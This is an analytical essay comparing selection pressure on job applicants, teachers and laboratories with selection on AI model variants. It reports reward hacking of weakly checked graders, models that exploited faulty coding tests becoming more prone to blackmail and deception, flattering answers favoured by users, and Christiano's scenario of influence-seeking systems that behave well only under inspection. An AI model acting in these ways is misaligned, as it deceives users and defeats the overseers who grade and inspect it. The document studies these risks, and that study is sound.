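A review can also change how people work, because they learn what it rewards. Economists long wondered why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by noting that most jobs involve several tasks, some hard to measure.

Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. This may lead the teacher to work harder on the basic skills tested, but also to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

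Let B₁ be the value to the school of an extra hour on tested skills, and B₂ the value of an extra hour on untested ones. For each hour the bonus adds to tested skills, the teacher takes d hours away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per hour can then be written as

$$b = \frac{B_1 - d\,B_2}{1 + r\sigma^2 k}$$

In the denominator, r is the teacher's dislike of risk, σ² is the random error in the test, and k measures how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome. The bonus should be smaller when the test is noisy, because more of the teacher's pay would depend on luck.

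Suppose the test has no random error, so the denominator is 1. An extra hour is worth $100 on tested skills and $150 on untested ones. If each extra hour on tested skills takes half an hour away from untested ones, the best bonus is $25. If it takes away 40 minutes, the best bonus is zero. If it takes away a full hour, the school should in theory penalise high scores. But if teaching one kind of skill makes the other easier to teach, d is negative and the best bonus exceeds $100.

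Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for a worker who will put in a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how those hours are split between tasks. On a fixed wage, this worker divides the time as the employer asks. With any bonus for the measured task, however small, the worker spends all the time on that task. If the job is worthless when the worker neglects the other task, a fixed wage is best even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

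This could explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner also wants courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to measure. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily. But homeowners also change their plans midway, which would make a deadline hard to enforce.

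Fast-food chains show a similar contrast. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In the model, strong incentives suit franchisees because they also bear the loss if they let the restaurant run down. An employed manager with the same incentives might raise this year's sales in ways that hurt the restaurant later.

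An employer can also divide the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another who is paid a fixed wage. Nothing in the model changes what workers want, so if the school drops the bonus, the teacher goes back to dividing time as before.

### Cheating and inflated scores in schools

In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell argued for what is now called Campbell's law: the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. This goes a little further than Goodhart's law, because it covers damage to the activity as well as to the measure.

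Schools provide some of the best evidence. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt estimated how often teachers or administrators in Chicago's public schools cheated on their pupils' behalf. They looked for two signs in the records of more than 35,000 classrooms from 1993 to 1999. The first was a large jump in scores followed by little progress the next year. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. The two signs rarely occur together in honest classrooms, so finding them together in more classrooms than expected suggests cheating.

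Jacob and Levitt's method estimated that cheating occurred in about 4–5% of classrooms each year. The true rate was probably higher, because the method detected fewer than 60% of cases when they tested it by altering six answers for half the pupils in a class.

They could then check their suspicions. In spring 2002, the school system retested more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the ordinary exam, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table shows average gains since the previous year in standard score points. The first two rows are for reading, and the third combines reading and mathematics.

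| Classrooms | Gain on the ordinary exam | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most strongly suspected of cheating | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspect classrooms lost more than half their gain, while those with apparently good teachers kept all of theirs. This is strong evidence that the method can distinguish cheating from good teaching.

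Teachers can also raise scores without cheating, by concentrating on the kinds of question on a particular test. To detect this, researchers compare the results with an audit test, a second test of the same subject for which teachers have little reason to prepare pupils. In the United States, they have mostly used a national survey of achievement. If scores rise on the first test but not on the second, the gain probably comes more from preparation for the first test than from a better grasp of the subject. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests never cover exactly the same material.

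Koretz, Linn and colleagues first identified such score inflation in a 1991 study of a district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no tangible sanctions, so scores can become inflated without formal penalties. Phelps (2017), in *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, goes further and rejects as a fallacy the claim that high stakes lead to teaching to the test and artificial gains.

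Higher stakes do seem to increase cheating, at least. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it could close those that didn't improve and dismiss or reassign their staff. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in others. In California, teachers at schools with large gains could receive rewards of up to $25,000, according to *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary from the NBER, an American economic research organisation. Jacob and Levitt cite several studies suggesting that such policies also produce real gains in learning.

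### How poor methods spread in science

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, describe how a profession's methods could get worse even if everyone in it were honest, unlike a teacher who changes answer sheets. They start by asking why the misuse of statistics continues even though statisticians have published guidelines against it for decades. An attendee at a 2015 symposium on unreliable research summed up the problem as "Poor methods get results."

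Smaldino and McElreath simulated a population of laboratories that test hypotheses and publish their findings. Laboratories that publish more are more likely to produce new laboratories, which inherit their methods with small random changes, while others disappear.

An example with invented numbers shows why this favours carelessness. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true, and every laboratory detects 80% of the true ones. A careful laboratory mistakenly confirms 5% of the false ones, while a careless laboratory mistakenly confirms 20%.

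| Results from 100 hypotheses | Careful laboratory | Careless laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| True findings | 8 | 8 |
| False findings | 4.5 | 18 |
| Share of findings that are false | 36% | 69% |

If journals publish only positive findings, a careless laboratory publishes about twice as many papers as a careful one, even before counting the time it saves. Its students are more likely to get jobs and run their own laboratories the way they learned. They may sincerely believe this is how to do research.

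In the simulation, rewarding publication lowered the quality of research and increased false discoveries. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* notes that having laboratories replicate one another's studies did not stop the decline. It also describes a separate model by Higginson and Munafò, in which research groups do best by seeking novel results with small studies that have only a 10–40% chance of detecting a real effect.

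The code for the original model contained an error. Laboratories were meant to differ in how often they replicated others' work, but the program always used the starting rate, so this trait couldn't affect which laboratories survived. In their correction, Smaldino and McElreath (2023) say that the paper's conclusions hold once the error is fixed. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, published the same year, reports an attempt to rebuild the model, with the original authors involved only at a later stage.

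*Open science and modified funding lotteries* examines ways to slow the decline, including publishing negative results. Some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results, and papers accepted this way report far more negative results than the general literature. In the example above, if all 100 results counted equally, the careless laboratory's only advantage would be speed. But publishing negative results may not be enough to slow the decline if they still bring less prestige than positive ones.

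A simulation can show that this process is possible, but not how much of the unreliable research in real journals it explains. Among the human cases, the process is the closest to the outer loop because laboratories pass their methods on to new laboratories, whereas promoting an employee after a good review doesn't create more employees with the same habits.

### Changing character or changing conduct

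Selection changes who does a job, while an incentive changes how people behave in it. The results can look the same. If a shop starts to reward sales, its staff may become pushier because it hires pushier people or because the existing staff push harder. If the shop then drops the reward, the existing staff should soon ease off, but the pushier hires should still be there.

There is more direct evidence on how incentives affect conduct. In Chicago, cheating rose where the new rules put the most pressure on staff. It was less common in classrooms with more pupils whose scores didn't count, where it brought less benefit, and in mixed-grade classrooms that took two different exams at once, where it was harder. This is what we would expect if staff were responding to their circumstances.

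Some of the cheating may still reflect lasting differences between people. Cheating was 9.6 percentage points more likely in a classroom where it had occurred in the same subject the previous year, compared with an average rate of 1.1% under the strictest definition. But the records didn't identify teachers, so the repeated cheating could also reflect pressures on the classroom, which tend to persist.

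There is a better case that selection changes character, though only the average character of a group. An employer who hires on integrity or conscientiousness should get staff who score higher on those traits, if applicants don't fake their answers. Hiring on something else has a weaker effect on those traits. In data that Sackett and colleagues cite, no two common hiring methods, including ability tests, structured interviews and integrity tests, correlated above 0.37. Picking the best of ten applicants on one method would therefore raise the average on any other by at most 0.57 standard deviations. This estimate comes from correlations between individuals, and a before-and-after study of a workforce's honesty would be better evidence.

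Neither kind of evidence shows that a measure changes a person's character. A Chicago teacher could have altered answer sheets under the threat of probation and remained as honest as before in everything else.

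## Whether AI models face stronger selection than people do

AI models face stronger selection than people in some senses and weaker selection in others, if we compare a developer choosing one variant from a batch with an employer choosing one applicant from a crowd. Stronger selection could mean that more candidates compete for each place, that choices are made more often, or that the measure is less noisy or covers more of what a candidate does. It could also mean that winners pass on their traits, or that candidates train on the same measure that decides who wins.

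### How harsh a single choice is

If an employer gives 200 job applicants a structured interview and hires the top scorer, that person will score about 2.7 standard deviations above the average applicant, by the best-of-N formula. The best of 27 model variants scores about 2.0 standard deviations above the average variant, so a single choice selects more strongly among the applicants than among the models.

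The employer gains less than this suggests, because structured interviews correlate with job performance at only about 0.42. Multiplying the earlier figure by this correlation gives an expected gain in performance of about 1.15 standard deviations. In the earlier example with 27 variants, the winner's general quality was 0.97 standard deviations above average. The two gains are close, but the figure for models depends on spreads invented for the example. A standard deviation also means something different in each case, because two hundred strangers differ a great deal and 27 variants of one base model may be nearly alike.

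Two hundred applicants per job is a realistic number. Employ, a recruiting software firm, reported an average of 207 applications per job in 2024 and 258 in 2025 (HR Dive, 2026). Job ads on Greenhouse, a rival platform, drew about 254 each (Fortune, 2026). But ICIMS (2026), which also sells recruiting software, counted only 31 applicants per open role. The best of 31 applicants would score about 2.1 standard deviations above average, almost the same as the best of 27 variants, and the best of 254 would score about 2.8 above. So having eight times as many applicants increases the best one's lead over the average by only about a third.

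Employers don't interview every applicant. According to Joveo (2026), a recruitment advertising company, recruiters often hire from the earliest applicants and never reach better ones who applied later. In *Recruiter Productivity*, Perry (2026) analysed 109 million applications handled by the software company Ashby. For technical jobs in early 2026, 3.6% of applications led to an interview, and employers interviewed 17.6 applicants for each person they hired.

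Choosing the best of 18 interviewees would raise expected performance by about 0.76 standard deviations. If the employer first picked the top 3.6% of applications by a résumé score that correlates with performance at 0.10, the old estimate for education, the gain would rise by about 0.2, to roughly 1.0. On these assumptions, a modern hiring process and a choice among 27 variants select for quality about equally strongly.

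However, a rejected job applicant usually finds work elsewhere, while a rejected model variant never reaches customers unless its developer finds another use for it. Hiring therefore mostly sorts people between employers. If 95% of the people who want a job have one, even a labour market that ranked everyone perfectly would leave the average worker only 0.11 standard deviations above the average of everyone who wants a job.

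### Noise, and how much behaviour anyone sees

Two supervisors' ratings of the same employees correlate at about 0.45 when employers collect them for decisions such as promotion. The equivalent for an arena is the correlation between variants' scores from two separate sets of votes. With 3,000 votes, a model's score has a random error of about 6.3 points. If the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation would be 400/(400 + 40), or 0.91. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the correlation falls to 0.39. An arena is much more consistent than supervisors when the variants differ widely in strength, and slightly less consistent when they are close in strength.

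A consistent measure can still predict the wrong thing. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, provides some evidence because it scores each attempt on both a visible development measure and hidden tests. A random attempt averaged 25.8 points on the hidden tests. Choosing the attempt with the best development score out of eight raised the average to 32.2, while choosing the one with the best hidden-test score would have raised it to 38.0.

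Selecting on the visible score therefore gained 6.4 of the 12.2 points available, or 52%. If the scores are roughly normal, that percentage is also the correlation between the visible and hidden scores, so it can be compared with the 0.42 for structured interviews. The comparison favors the benchmark, because both of its scores measure the same task, while an interviewer has to predict months of varied work. The candidates were also repeated attempts by one model, not different models. Despite the average gain, selection sometimes failed completely. On three software tasks, the model Argon's attempt with the best development score got zero on the hidden tests.

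Hiring software also adds noise to the selection of people. Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026) reports that only 21% of recruiters in one survey were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people.

Developers see more varied behaviour before they choose a model than employers see before they hire. According to Perry, the average technical hire spends about 3.5 hours in interviews before getting an offer. Arena normally collects at least 1,000 votes on an unreleased model, and the developer will usually have run thousands of benchmark questions. A developer can also test a model in a hundred invented emergencies, or change one word in a question and ask it again. The model can respond to each one with no memory of the others, which an applicant could not do.

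An employer gets a better view after hiring someone, since supervisors and colleagues watch the new employee do the real job for months. Tests before a model's release can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model seriously misleads someone in one conversation out of 10,000, then 1,000 test conversations have only about a 10% chance of including even one case. At ten million conversations a day, the released model would do it about a thousand times a day.

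### What the winner passes on

The biggest difference between hiring a person and choosing a model is what happens afterward. A new employee does one job, while a winning model may answer hundreds of millions of people. The developer may also build the next model from the first model's weights or train it on the first model's answers.

An employer can't make the next applicant a copy of the last successful one. Habits do still spread at work, since colleagues imitate one another, managers may hire people like themselves, and laboratories pass their methods on to new laboratories.

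Suppose that flattery correlates with the selection score at 0.36 in both cases, as in the earlier example. The highest-scoring of 200 applicants would then be about 1.0 standard deviation more flattering than the average applicant. When the employer hires again, the new pool has the same average flattery as before, whereas a developer who builds each batch of variants from the previous winner starts from a higher average every time.

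| Round | Flattery of the new hire (best of 200) | Flattery of the new model (best of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.6 |

The model overtakes the new hires in the second round, even though each choice selects less strongly. The last row is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that every batch varies as much as the first and inherits the trait in full, whereas most of the gains in Hu and Tang's loops came early. It also assumes that nobody notices the flattery and removes it.

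Rounds of selection come quickly in AI development. Meta built 15 versions of its character chatbot in about 16 months. The 11 developers that Baack and colleagues studied announced 139 models in 2025, an average of about 13 each, though many belonged to separate product lines. In Employ's data, only 12.1% of new hires left within a year in 2025, so most people probably go through hiring less than once a year, with perhaps an annual review in between.

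### Practising for the measure

People also train for the measures used to judge them. A recent example is "tokenmaxxing", in which employees run up their use of AI because their employer tracks it. Maurer (2026) concludes in *‘Tokenmaxxing’ Offers HR a Valuable Lesson About Metrics* that employees will often work towards the metric if a company measures activity instead of results. Quartz (2026) explains the habit with Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, and points out that a rise in AI use can't show whether the company produced anything more.

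Models practise on a much larger scale than people do. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, says he hears that every AI company has teams that keep adding new tasks to reinforcement learning. He thinks developers inadvertently take ideas for these tasks from the benchmarks they want to do well on at launch, which leads Patel to suggest that the researchers, rather than the models, may be the ones reward hacking.

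Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever says models resemble the first student, "but even more". At half an hour per problem, 10,000 hours would cover 20,000 problems. The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 5.3 million attempts, about 265 times as many. This ratio exaggerates the difference in what they learn, because a person learns much more from each problem, but it does show how much more often a model can be changed by grading.

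Models also get clearer feedback than people do, because reinforcement learning grades their attempts. Rejected job applicants often hear nothing, which 48% of entry-level job seekers in an ICIMS survey named as their top frustration. These applicants face heavy selection but have little information about what to change.

Sutskever argues more broadly that models generalise much worse than people. If so, intensive practice might leave most of a model's other behaviour unchanged, as it seems to have done for the models optimised for SWE-bench. But the models that learned to exploit faulty coding tests also became more prone to blackmail and deception, so some habits spread to other behaviour. More practice doesn't reliably change a model's dispositions more, and nobody can yet predict which habits will spread.

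### Christiano's argument about easy measures

In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave an early reason to expect machine learning to select more strongly than human institutions do. He starts by comparing two ways to influence a voter, Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote can't rely on trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. They have to understand why a piece of advice would lead to a good outcome.

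Institutions already tend to pursue the version of a goal that is easier to measure. A police force can reduce reported crime instead of preventing crime, and an adviser can make people say they are more satisfied instead of helping them live better lives. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap between how well we achieve measurable goals and hard-to-measure ones, because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for reaching the measurable ones.

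If a computer only picks the best strategy from a list, and results are normally distributed, the benefit of a larger search grows slowly. The best of a million strategies is only about three times as far above average as the best of ten. Christiano's argument is stronger when each attempt builds on the last successful one, as in training, or when a few strategies work far better than anything a person would have tried.

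He expects people to cope for a while by noticing bad proxies and improving them. But as the systems become more complex, people will no longer be able to judge these fixes by reasoning alone. They will have to develop the fixes by trial and error too, which requires another measurable goal. In his example, police forces end up reducing complaints by hiding their failures and giving the public a false sense of security.

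The second half of the essay concerns systems that seek influence, which would do well in training because good performance is a way to gain influence. Selecting for systems that seem nice might make matters worse, because seeming nice would become the best strategy for a system that wasn't. A person who behaves well only until they are promoted poses the same problem. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He sees some hope because training changes successful behaviour gradually and might settle on roughly the right goals before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to work.

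The essay describes what could happen if developers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want, but it isn't a forecast that they will. In the comments, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman replied that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment further and to undo harms such as manipulation by systems that maximise clicks. He thought the pressure towards what is easy to measure would either be reversed early or end in a near-total loss of control.

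In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt thinks models already in use misbehave mainly because of how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. If a grader can't tell whether the work is good, reinforcement learning rewards work that looks good. He says remedies such as inoculation prompting have not overcome this in practice, though he isn't sure how much of the problem would remain if the grading were perfect. Supervisors also have employees whose work is hard to judge, but they don't grade each employee millions of times.

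One objection, which works well for obvious failures, is that people usually notice when an optimisation method gives absurd results. The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a powerful optimisation method in the 1940s, once used it to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the options, and the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more failures, he chose a common-sense diet. A slightly too agreeable answer is much harder to spot, and in April 2025 the users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to prefer such answers.

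### Why people may face as much pressure

Evolution shaped people's ancestors for billions of years, which is far more selection than any hiring process applies. Sutskever describes a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that evolution gave people emotions that guide their choices, and that models may or may not be able to learn an equivalent from text.

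The example shows how deeply selection can shape a disposition that ordinary tests miss. It doesn't show that credentials put strong pressure on people, because evolution favoured survival and reproduction rather than performance in interviews. Models also inherit some of what evolution produced, since they learn from human writing.

Upbringing and school are closer comparisons, because they reward and correct particular behaviour. Thirteen years of school at about 1,000 hours a year come to 13,000 hours, more than Sutskever's first student spent on programming, and teachers grade much of the work. A fair comparison between a finished model and an adult applicant therefore counts the training of both. But school measures many things, and teachers differ in what they want from the same child, whereas a training run can apply one reward to millions of answers.

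People also know they are being judged, so a measure can change their behavior faster than selection could, as it did among Chicago's teachers, and they can stop when the incentive ends. A model can respond to a new instruction just as quickly, but a habit learned in training persists until a developer trains it out or suppresses it with other instructions.

Developers have more control over what they select than employers do. They can test every variant for honesty, reject those that fail, or release none of them. Rejecting dishonest variants need not lower the best benchmark score much. Suppose an honesty check rejects 14 of 27 variants, and its results are unrelated to benchmark scores. The best of the remaining 13 would score about 1.7 standard deviations above average instead of 2.0, a loss of about a sixth of the gain from selection. If dishonest variants tend to score higher, perhaps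 because users like what they say, the loss would be larger, and a developer under competition would be more tempted to relax the check.

A check that plays no part in training can also work against a bad reward. Training may favour a model that a careless grader rates highly, but the same model may then fail the developer's inspection, so the two pressures partly cancel out. The exception is the kind of system Christiano worries about, which would behave well during the inspection.

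### What a direct comparison would need

Hiring researchers have decades of data on people, but the figures for models come from a few company records and one audit, and they rely heavily on assumptions.

| Comparison | Who seems to face more pressure | What the judgement rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per choice | People if 200 apply, neither if 31 do | Recruiting data, and one audit's count of 27 variants |
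| Choices per year | Models | Counts of releases, and turnover among new hires |
| Accuracy of the measure | Unclear | Hiring research for people, but assumed spreads for variants |
| Share of behaviour measured | Models before the choice, people after it | Interview hours and vote counts, which have no common scale |
| Inheritance from the winner | Models | Documented model lineages, but an assumed gain per round |
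| Training on the measure | Models | Records from a few training runs, and Sutskever's second-hand account |

The last two rows are the best argument that AI models face stronger selection than people do, but the evidence in them is more about how selection works than how much it has changed any particular trait.

To measure the strength of selection directly, researchers would give every applicant and every model variant, including the rejected ones, the same test of one trait, such as willingness to tell someone an unwelcome truth. They could then compare each winner with the average of its pool.

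One choice would reveal very little, since luck and other traits also affect which candidate wins. In the flattery example, the expected shift was 1.0 standard deviation for a hire and 0.73 for a model. To distinguish these two shifts reliably, researchers would need about 190 choices of each kind, more than all the releases that Baack and colleagues counted in 2025. They would need far fewer choices if they used every candidate's result, not just the winner's. Ten choices among 27 variants would give 270 results, enough to estimate a correlation of 0.36 to within about 0.1.

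The researchers would also have to report plain rates, such as how often each candidate misled someone, because a standard deviation among variants may be much smaller than one among people. They would then need to repeat the tests on the next model and the next year's applicants. If the next model's rate had moved most of the way towards the winner's while the new applicants' rate had not changed, that would be direct evidence that the effects of selection build up in models but not in people.
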